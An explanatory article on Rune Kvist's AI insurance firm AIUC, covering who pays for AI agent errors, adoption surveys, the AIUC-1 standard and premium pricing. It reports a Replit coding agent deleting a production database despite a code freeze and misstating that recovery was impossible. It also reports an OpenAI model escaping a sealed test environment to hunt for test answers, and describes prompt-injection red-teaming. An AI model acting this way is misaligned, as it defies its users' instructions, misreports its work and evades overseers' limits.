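# Rune Kvist on AI Agent Liability, Enterprise Adoption and the Pricing of AI Risk

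## Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake

Rune Kvist is co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal in plain language, plans, and then acts with little or no human oversight, for example by sending messages, issuing refunds or editing files. Kvist argues that companies hold back from using agents because nobody has priced the risk that one will fail, and that insurance tied to testing can set that price and remove the obstacle.

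Kvist read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. In early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he became Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to VentureBeat's report on AIUC's launch. He co-founded AIUC with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. Dattani was a McKinsey partner who led work on global insurance before becoming chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by AIUC investor Emergence, dates the company to 2024.

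The company announced its plans on July 23, 2025, along with a $15 million seed round. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, led the round and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. Neely (2026), a governance adviser in Sydney, reported a further $40 million in *AIUC $40m*, a short post of September 22. That figure is second-hand, since Neely cites an interview with Kvist on Latent Space, and the post names no investors.

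Kvist's case rests on a change in what software vendors promise. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still responsible for the accounts, but the vendor of an AI agent offers to do the accounts. Once a company makes that offer, Kvist said in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility." AIUC said in its launch statement, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), that customers do not know whom they could hold accountable if something went wrong. Both sources have an interest in this concern, since AIUC makes money from it and Orrick, the law firm that hosted the interview, helped write AIUC-1, the standard against which AIUC certifies agents. The way courts and companies have responded to real failures is better evidence.

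### What a policy does

In a hypothetical example, a retailer buys an AI agent from a vendor to run its returns desk. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use. The vendor built the agent on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which usually comes from a third company.

The retailer buys insurance against the agent's mistakes. It pays a yearly premium of $20,000, and the insurer pays out at most $1 million, which is the policy's limit. A clause called an exclusion removes regulators' fines from the coverage. If the agent promises customers $1.4 million in refunds that the retailer has to honor, the insurer pays $1 million and the retailer pays the other $400,000.

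The insurer first had to decide whether to cover the retailer, on what terms and at what price. This is called underwriting, and it requires an estimate of expected losses. Suppose the insurer expects one failure costing $100,000 every ten years. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, which is half the premium. The other half covers the insurer's expenses, its profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong. If the insurer has no idea whether to expect a failure every ten years or every ten weeks, it cannot set a sensible premium, which is what Kvist means when he says that the risk has no price.

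Now suppose the retailer buys nothing new and relies on its old general liability policy. That policy does not mention AI, and no part of the premium pays for AI losses, yet the wording may be broad enough to cover them. Insurers call this silent coverage, and the retailer may learn whether it is covered only by making a claim and arguing about it. The $20,000 policy is affirmative coverage, which names AI losses and includes them in the premium. Insurers may not leave the ambiguity in older policies for long, since Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, already describes them as pulling back.

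### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on who pays is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to Moffatt's screenshot, quoted in the ruling, the chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could still get the reduced rate by filling in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued." The reply linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule, under which nobody could claim the fare after traveling.

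Moffatt booked and flew, then applied for the refund on November 17. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," pointed to the link, and offered no refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

The case became famous for Air Canada's main argument, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline gave no reason for this. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, concluded that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." The phrase "a separate legal entity" is his description of the argument, though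 retellings often attribute it to Air Canada. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

With that out of the way, Rivers applied an old tort, negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, as a company dealing with its customer.
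2. The statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada made it negligently. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.
5. The reliance cost Moffatt money.

The money came to C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was damages, the gap between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest added C$36.14 and tribunal fees C$125. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, while the decision has C$1,630.36, so a slip in the addition seems to have cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

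So the deployer paid. Rivers names no vendor, and whether Air Canada recovered anything from whoever built the chatbot is unknown.

People have drawn broader conclusions from this ruling than it supports. The tribunal is a quasi-judicial body that hears claims of up to C$5,000, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains, and its decisions do not bind any other court. The sum involved, C$812, is also too small to change an airline's plans.

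Two gaps in the reasoning matter more than the size of the award. First, Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but never filed the relevant pages, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defense. A deployer that does produce its terms might fare better, but the ruling doesn't address that case. Second, Rivers found Air Canada negligent for failing to take reasonable care; he did not hold that a company must pay for every wrong answer. The decision records no evidence about what testing, if any, Air Canada had done, and a deployer with extensive test results could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care.

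The decision does not support calling the chatbot's answer a hallucination, meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, though commentators routinely do. Kvist comes close when he lists "hallucinating your refund policy" among the embarrassments that companies fear. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers relied on a general description of chatbots as automated systems that respond to a person's input. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models already existed, so the chatbot could have used one, but a scripted bot with an outdated line would fit the facts equally well. The airline's remark that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot suggests, if anything, a script.

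Whether a chatbot is scripted or generative doesn't affect who pays, because Rivers's reasoning covers a static page as well as a language model. But it matters a lot for the price of the risk. Someone can permanently fix a wrong line in a script, while a generative system can be right a thousand times and wrong on the next answer, so an insurer has to estimate how often it will fail. Moffatt is decent evidence that deployers are liable for their chatbots' mistakes, but it doesn't help with that estimate.

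The separate-entity idea has become a little less outlandish. In July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms (Claims Journal, 2026). The plan would not cover an airline's chatbot, which is not a firm. But if customers can ever sue an AI system itself, they will want to know whether it has money to pay their claims.

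### Wolf River Electric and the model maker

A suit against Google involves much larger sums. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, noticed canceled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, and sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

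The complaint has details that Moffatt's case lacked. It alleges that Google's summary cited many sources and that none of them contained the claim, which, if true, makes it a hallucination in the strict sense. It also ties the false statement to specific losses, including a customer who walked away from a $150,000 contract after the chief executive explained that the story was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones of its kind, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and seems able to prove financial losses.

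Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint. By June 2025 its estimate had grown to between $110 million and $210 million. Google then tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, ruled that it had missed the thirty-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. He did not decide whether Google owes anything, so as of that ruling Wolf River was still bearing the whole loss.

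If Wolf River wins, Google alone pays, because it makes the foundation model, builds the search product on it and offers that product to the public. The suit will therefore show little about how a separate model maker, vendor and deployer would divide a loss. An AI Overview is also not an agent, because it only publishes text. The suit does illustrate the position of outsiders. A company can write terms and conditions for its customers, but Wolf River signed nothing before Google's system wrote about it.

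In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on July 24, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss another AI defamation suit against Google. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether Google is liable. According to Claims Journal, the judge put off the novel questions, including the plaintiff's allegation that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its model. He said he had learned this from the chatbot. A German court went further and held Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google will appeal, according to Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*.

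### Replit's coding agent

Jason Lemkin's story involves a full AI agent but no court case. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose tools let people make software by describing it. He posted about the experiment on X as it went along. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Its messages to Lemkin ruled out any recovery, but he tried the rollback himself and it worked.

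Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly, offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The vendor therefore voluntarily bore a small part of the loss, while the user lost days and had a bad fright. Nobody is publicly known to have brought a claim against the maker of the underlying foundation model.

If the rollback had failed, Lemkin's loss would have been different in kind from Air Canada's. Moffatt was a customer with a claim against the deployer, and liability insurance covers such claims. Lemkin was in the deployer's position and the damaged property was his own, so a policy that covers only what the policyholder owes to others would have paid him nothing. He would have needed insurance for his own data, or a vendor that had both a duty to pay him and the money to do it. Goldman reported that AIUC's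 policies are supposed to cover customers as well as vendors when an agent causes harm, but a buyer in Lemkin's position would want to check that the wording includes damage to the buyer's own data.

### How the loss travels

An injured person usually seeks compensation from the deployer, the company they dealt with. The deployer can try to pass the loss to the vendor, and the vendor to the model maker. These later steps depend mostly on contracts, and software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes at roughly the fees the buyer paid over the past year. Neely describes the premise behind AIUC as a $20 coding agent that can do $200 million of damage. Those figures are a slogan rather than a record of a real loss, but they show why the cap matters, since a customer who paid $20 a month could recover only about $240.

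The deployer therefore tends to bear the loss, as it did in Moffatt. This supports Kvist's view that buyers have good reason to be nervous. Large buyers can shift some of the risk without insurance by negotiating a higher cap on the vendor's liability or a promise from the vendor to cover certain claims, but small buyers have to accept the standard terms.

Sometimes the loss stays with whoever suffered it. Eric Alston, of the University of Wyoming's College of Law, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) that the law can sometimes find a defendant, either a deployer who ignored warnings or a developer who shipped a defect. He expects a growing class of harms with no such defendant. Some will arise from the interaction of many agents that are each harmless alone. In others, whoever set the agent to work will be anonymous, beyond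 the courts' reach or too poor to pay. Because damages are no use against a defendant who can't be identified or has no money, Alston proposes automated penalties, arranged before any harm occurs, for a core of these cases. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also finds the present rules inadequate and calls for three changes that would hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

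This is a problem for anyone who wants insurance to do the job of regulation. A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. Where the law leaves the loss with the victim, the insurer owes nothing, and the company behind the agent has less reason to buy a policy or submit to the tests that come with one. Kvist seems to recognize that insurance depends on liability law. In *What Will You Build For*, an interview with Cosmos Institute, whose venture arm backs AIUC, he named the scholar Gillian Hadfield as underrated. She favors private markets in standards, audits and risk pricing, with government supplying the oversight and the liability rules that make them work. The kind of insurance AIUC arranges will appeal most to a bank or an airline, which, unlike the anonymous operator in Alston's example, has assets to lose and an address where it can be served with a lawsuit.

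## Does unpriced risk keep companies from using AI agents?

A bank that expects to pay for an AI agent's mistakes still has to decide whether to use one. Suppose a vendor offers it an agent to handle customer complaints from start to finish. Since the vendor promises finished work, the bank asks who is responsible for errors, and the question goes to a risk officer. The officer can only approve or refuse, and has no record of how often such agents fail or what a failure costs. A refusal will also be easier to defend afterwards. An outside firm that has tested agents for many companies can judge the risk better. If an insurer then uses that judgment to set a premium, the bank can weigh the risk like any other expense. For example, an agent that saves $300,000 a year is still worth using with a $20,000 premium.

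That is Kvist's account of why adoption stalls and how to restart it. In July 2025 he told VentureBeat that companies are "walking a tightrope." They can stay on the sidelines while competitors overtake them, or go ahead and risk headlines about a chatbot that produces Nazi propaganda or discriminates against job applicants. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he and Dattani presented standards, audits and insurance together as "AI confidence infrastructure." He returned to the subject on the Latent Space podcast in September 2026. According to Neely's summary, the premise of that interview is that adoption now depends more on trust in agents than on what they can do.

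Kvist's reason for trusting the outside firm is that "insurers have an incentive to tell the truth." An insurer that exaggerates a risk loses customers to a cheaper rival, and one that plays it down has to pay claims its premiums didn't account for. This incentive works well in car insurance, where claims arrive every week, but in a new line of business an insurer can undercharge for years before the big claims come in. Kvist also told VentureBeat that large insurers' balance sheets would back AIUC's policies. Because AIUC runs the tests and other companies pay the claims, its incentive to be truthful depends on how much it shares in the losses.

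### Two meanings of "unpriced"

The word "unpriced" covers two different problems. The bank in the example hesitates because it cannot estimate its own losses. An insurer may be covering AI risk without charging for it, through silent coverage.

AIUC's July 2026 report puts most of its weight on the insurer's problem. In it, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite an estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in silent coverage. (The report has 37 authors, among them Kvist, Dattani and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE. A note warns that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.)

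The two problems should push adoption in opposite directions. A company that can't estimate its losses has a reason to wait, while one that knows it has silent coverage has a reason to go ahead, because it is protected for free. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, found that more than 60 percent of medium and large firms in their survey believed their existing insurance covered risks from generative AI. Some of them are surely wrong, but a firm that believes it is covered isn't holding back for lack of coverage.

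Allen, whose paper the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published, more or less concedes this. Companies' current blanket policies mostly cover AI, so the gap is not yet much of a problem. Allen expects problems at coming renewals, as insurers exclude AI from their standard policies. His claim is that a lack of insurance will slow adoption, not that it already has.

### The surveys behind the claim

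Trout and colleagues write that about 60 percent of business leaders have deliberately slowed their rollout of AI because they feared it would make mistakes or break down. The figure comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by the chief marketing officer of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It refers to the 640 chief executives BCG surveyed, not to business leaders in general.

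The number is still striking, but it supports only the first half of Kvist's argument, that fear of failure slows companies down. Apotheker reports nothing about how long the delays lasted or whether liability was the worry. An executive who spends three extra months testing a chatbot because it gives bad answers has slowed implementation over errors, and insurance would not improve those answers.

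BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) also reports that respondents expected their companies to spend about 1.7 percent of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8 percent the year before. Chief executives said more than 30 percent of their AI investment would go to agents. Only 6 percent of organizations planned to pull back if the year's investments failed to pay off. Insurance companies, which have been excluding AI from the policies they sell, planned to raise their own AI spending from 0.6 to 1.9 percent of revenue.

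BCG also asked all 2,360 respondents to name the three AI risks that concerned them most:

| Concern | Share naming it | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 53% | down 12 points |
| Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions | 41% | down 7 points |
| Regulatory or compliance challenges | 39% | down 5 points |
| Technological failure | 38% | up 6 points |
| Geopolitical instability | 17% | up 10 points |
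| Environmental impact | 13% | up 8 points |

Liability isn't on the list, though several of the entries involve it, since a data breach or a malfunction can lead to a lawsuit. The table therefore doesn't show how liability ranks. BCG's sorting of the chief executives into three groups supports Kvist more. The largest group, about 70 percent of the executives, are confident about AI but invest only when they see clear value and low risk. Those are the customers he describes, although most of them are evidently finding projects that meet that standard.

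The figures on demand for insurance come from Jia and colleagues, writing for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. In February 2025 the researchers surveyed 600 people with a say in corporate insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 percent said they would value insurance for generative AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

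The survey included only organizations already using generative AI. This is a reasonable way to find customers for AI insurance, but it leaves out every company that avoided AI because it couldn't get insurance. The survey therefore can't measure how many such companies exist.

The willingness to pay is also doubtful. Respondents chose between bands measured against their organization's current insurance costs. For a firm that spends $200,000 a year on insurance, 10 percent means another $20,000, but respondents weren't committing to spend it. Jia and colleagues call the result surprisingly high and advise caution in a footnote, but Trout and colleagues repeat the number without that advice. Over 70 percent of medium and large firms said they would pay the extra 10 percent, against less than 40 percent of the smallest firms, which are least able to negotiate better terms with a vendor.

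When Jia and colleagues asked what made generative AI hard to implement, the top answers were a shortage of skilled people (36.5 percent) and problems with the quality and accessibility of data (34.2 percent). In Germany and France, the top answer was resistance from colleagues, employees or customers. Liability was not among the options here either. A more recent survey of 152 chief executives, BCG's *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026), attributes the failure to scale AI up to poor execution. More than half of the executives cited a missing link between AI and profit and loss, and only 14 percent had clearly defined the effect on profit and loss for all their AI projects. BCG sells advice on execution, so its diagnosis deserves the same skepticism as AIUC's. Still, a company that doesn't know what its agent earns will struggle to decide whether a $20,000 premium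 is worth paying.

### A deal and a think-tank paper

Kvist cites one case in which his method apparently worked. Ada, which sells customer-support agents, wanted a deal with what he calls a top five social media company. He told VentureBeat that AIUC "ran independent tests on the risks" and that this helped close the deal.

Kvist is the only source for this story, and he did not name the buyer. If the story is accurate, it closely fits the outside-judge step of his argument, since the buyer hesitated, a third party produced data, and the buyer went ahead. But he credits the tests and doesn't mention an insurance policy. The buyer may have needed only the information, in which case a good testing laboratory could have done as much as an insurer. AIUC would presumably answer that a laboratory loses nothing when it is wrong. Trout and colleagues argue similarly that firms selling AI assurance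 lack a financial stake to match the risks they assess.

Allen argues in the CSIS paper that, for many businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited, because customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't show proof of coverage. Allen's example is Iranian oil. Ships need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian crude.

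Terminals turn away uninsured tankers, but nothing similar stops an uninsured AI agent unless buyers start demanding coverage, and few seem to be doing so now. If large companies begin to require AI coverage from their vendors, as they already require other kinds of insurance, Allen's argument will become much stronger.

The paper is also less independent of AIUC than one might expect of a think-tank analysis. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored it and developed the idea of licensed private verifiers for AI, one of the paper's four recommendations. Bri Treece of Fathom co-wrote AIUC's report, as did Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom Allen quotes as saying that adoption is faster where AI governance is robust. These ties don't make Allen wrong, but the paper and the report should not count as two independent sources.

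### Growth without the insurance

Enterprise spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Trout and colleagues, who are on AIUC's side, cite the figure to show how fast insurers' exposure is growing. It is also the best evidence against the claim that companies are waiting for insurance, because hardly anyone that year had a policy that named AI and charged for it.

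Kvist could reply that spending would have grown even faster with insurance, which is possible but hard to test. He could also argue that unpriced risk holds back some companies and that the average hides this, which is much easier to believe than the general claim. Trout and colleagues report that demand for coverage is concentrated among technology vendors, companies backed by private equity or venture capital, and professional fields such as finance, law and medicine. A hospital may well refuse an agent that a software startup would readily install.

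In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that some industry figures consider the warnings about AI liability overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance products. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, Dattani replied that legal liability had held back broader use of AI at larger companies. He said businesses can't adopt AI until they know that somebody has "quantified and managed" the risk. As a general statement this is false, since businesses are rapidly adopting AI without knowing this. He also didn't address the charge about motive, though a motive to sell insurance wouldn't make him wrong about liability.

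Some people with nothing to sell also have doubts. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law whom Allen cites, argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to grow, as one did for cyber insurance. The day after AIUC launched, Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that AI founders, whose companies AIUC hopes to certify, had mixed reactions to the launch.

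Vendors could also make the insurance less necessary by promising to cover their customers' losses. According to Allen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of defamation, discrimination, bodily injury or harm from an agent's autonomous actions. For those, the usual cap of a year's fees applies. Allen adds that large companies would refuse these terms from any other supplier, but routinely accept them from model providers because the alternative is to do without frontier AI. Allen means this as a complaint about bargaining power, but it also shows that large buyers, with lawyers who can read the contract, are taking on the liability and deploying anyway.

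Reputation is a harder problem for the argument, because Kvist's own examples depend on it. If a company's chatbot spews Nazi propaganda, a $1 million payment won't undo the public relations disaster. Companies seem to understand this. Respondents to Jia and colleagues' survey ranked the generative AI risks they wanted insurance to cover, putting cybersecurity first, liability second and reputation last of the six listed. Testing and the safeguards an insurer demands can make such a disaster less likely, but a company can buy both without the policy.

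### The $200 billion estimate

AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output depends on insurers doing their part. Trout and colleagues attribute this estimate to the company rather than to all the authors, and explain the method in a footnote.

AIUC starts with US gross domestic product of $30 trillion and assumes it grows 2 percent a year for ten years, which gives $36.57 trillion. It then adds 5.4 percent for AI, or $1.97 trillion, based on research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the body of the report, AIUC describes 5.4 percent as the most the IMF expects, but in the footnote it treats the figure as the main estimate. The IMF also scores countries on their readiness for AI, and gives the United States 0.77 out of 1. AIUC assumes that poor insurance would lower this score to 0.71 and good insurance would raise it to 0.79, and it scales the benefit from AI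 in proportion to the score.

| Scenario | Readiness score | AI's boost to GDP | Value in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor insurance | 0.71 | 4.98% | $1.82 trillion |
| IMF score | 0.77 | 5.40% | $1.97 trillion |
| Good insurance | 0.79 | 5.54% | $2.03 trillion |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about $205 billion, or roughly half a percent of GDP in the tenth year.

The estimate depends on raising the US readiness score from 0.71 to 0.79, and AIUC chose both numbers. The footnote cites no evidence that insurance changes a country's readiness by 0.08 or any other amount. Each hundredth of a point is worth about $26 billion, so an effect a quarter as large would give $51 billion. The assumed effect is also very large. AIUC places all of it in the part of the index that deals with regulation and ethics, which makes up a quarter of the score, so a change of 0.08 is almost a third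 of the distance between the worst and best possible marks on that part.

The calculation is a reasonable way to estimate how much would be at stake if insurance had a certain effect on adoption. It isn't evidence that insurance has that effect, because AIUC assumed it.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

A risk officer's level of concern should depend on how often AI goes wrong and how badly. To estimate how often, AIUC has built an index of incidents relative to use, modeled on road-safety researchers' measure of deaths per mile driven. The incident figure combines four measures: public reports, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The use figure combines measures such as numbers of users, messages sent and enterprise spending.

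From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent. The number of incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years, although the total number of incidents almost quadrupled.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their index. It has only three annual data points and mixes real harms with misuse that companies caught in time. Most of the usage data concerns consumers, while AIUC insures companies. Companies have strong reasons to hide their failures, so nobody knows the true rate inside them. When the researchers remove any one data series, the ratio still falls, reaching 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level by 2025. But the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold,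 so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. Even that figure is ambiguous, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

The average loss per incident, however, seems to be growing. Trout and colleagues cite the progression from Air Canada's refund in 2022 to Wolf River's claim against Google in 2025 to wrongful death suits, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. If incidents per use fall to a fifth but the average loss grows more than fivefold, each use of AI costs more to insure even though AI has become more reliable.

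Nobody has shown that the average loss has grown that much. The examples are the most dramatic cases of their years, and the larger sums are what plaintiffs want or might get, not what courts have awarded. The worst case also tends to get worse as the number of cases rises, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 4,000 is usually taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. Record losses would therefore have risen somewhat even if the typical incident had stayed the same.

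A better reason to expect larger losses is that agents can now do more damage. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. According to Allen, OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the intruder was one of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking skills in a sealed environment with the safeguards off, and the model broke out to look for the answers to the test. It touched no customer data. Allen also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. These were tests of powerful models, some with safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence of how often a bank's complaints agent will fail, but they suggest that the worst outcome is now more serious than a C$812 refund.

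Even a perfect index would describe AI in general, but the bank's risk officer has to decide whether to approve a particular agent. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that handle financial advice. They may look alike from the outside, but their risks differ enormously if only one has robust output filters and suitable human oversight.

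## How an agent's risk is tested and priced

The bank's risk officer needs a risk estimate for one complaints agent, so somebody has to test that agent with its own instructions, tools and safeguards. Results for similar products aren't enough. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from leading models of similar capability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards than others.

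AIUC tests agents against its standard, AIUC-1. The vendor of the complaints agent applies for certification. If the agent passes, the vendor can show the certificate to the bank and the test results to an insurer.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The version released on July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas. The full text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company filed that month with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

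| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unauthorized actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Log what the agent does and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

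Some requirements are optional, such as flagging high-risk outputs for human review. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, while ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, will probably change about every five years.

Requirement D001 deals with hallucinations. The vendor should check the agent's facts, flag answers in which the agent has low confidence, and require citations for factual claims. It may also show users confidence levels or disclaimers. One suitable safeguard is a groundedness filter, which compares a draft answer with the bank's documents and blocks the answer if the documents don't support it. If the agent drafts a promise to refund a fee within 90 days and the bank's policy allows only 30, the filter should catch the error before the customer sees it. D002 requires outside tests for hallucinations at least every three months. Under E003, the vendor needs a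 written plan for a hallucination that costs customers a lot of money, including who is responsible and how to suspend the agent.

Trout and colleagues compare four AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on test scores. They liken this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC-1's hallucination requirements, D001 and D002, set no maximum error rate as worded, so a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how often the agent gets things wrong. According to a disclaimer about the comparison, three AIUC employees co-wrote the report, but the title page lists four people from the company.

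Certification takes about four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, one of the audit firms. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps close them, then runs the technical tests. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, an outside auditor assembles the evidence and writes a report for AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts twelve months and requires new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

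An insurer will also want to know what the agent is allowed to do. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two," under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to read untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. If an agent has all three, a malicious message can trick it into sending private data to an attacker. A complaints agent needs all three because it reads customers' letters, looks up their accounts, and sends replies and refunds. The bank could have an employee approve every reply and refund, but that would reduce the savings that made the agent attractive. AIUC-1 treats limits on an agent's transactions as a core safeguard and human approval as a supplementary one.

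### How bad and how often

Car insurers set prices using records of millions of crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, and one from two years ago would mostly cover products that have since changed. AIUC therefore uses two kinds of test instead.

Red teaming shows how bad a failure can be. A tester might pose as an angry customer and demand a refund that the bank doesn't owe over ten messages, since an agent that refuses the first request may grant the tenth. Another tester might attach a letter with a hidden instruction telling the agent to send account details to a stranger. If the testers can get a $500 refund but nothing worse, the insurer has some reason to expect modest losses. It has a better reason if the payment system rejects anything above $500, because a failed attack shows only that these testers didn't find a way to do more damage.

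Performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The tester gives it thousands of typical complaints and counts the mistakes. Red teaming can't measure this rate, because customers don't behave like determined attackers. But a performance evaluation may miss a rare request that leads the agent to empty an account.

Rare failures are hard to count even with a large test. Suppose an agent makes no serious errors in 5,000 test conversations. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,700. For a bank with a million conversations a year, that still allows for up to about 600 serious errors. The tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a serious error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that got insurance with its certificate,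 describes AIUC-1 as using thousands of adversarial simulations, which is too few to establish rates that low directly. Automated tests can be much larger, but they give reliable rates only if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for turning these results into a price:

**Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

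Severity is the average cost of a claim. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents or from what the same mistake costs when a human employee makes it. They can use red teaming to judge the worst cases. They estimate probability by evaluating the agent's performance. Exposure is how much the agent is used, and is best measured directly because revenue and headcount are poor guides to how much work a company gives its agents. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor for the greater cost of errors in fields such as finance. The accumulation loading covers the chance that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once.

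The following numbers for the bank's complaints agent are invented. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a year and produces one claim per 100,000 conversations, at an average cost of $4,000 per claim.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 10 × $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Good safeguards | × 0.8 | $32,000 |
| Financial sector | × 1.5 | $48,000 |
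| Accumulation loading | × 1.25 | $60,000 |
| Profit margin of 20% | ÷ 0.8 | $75,000 |

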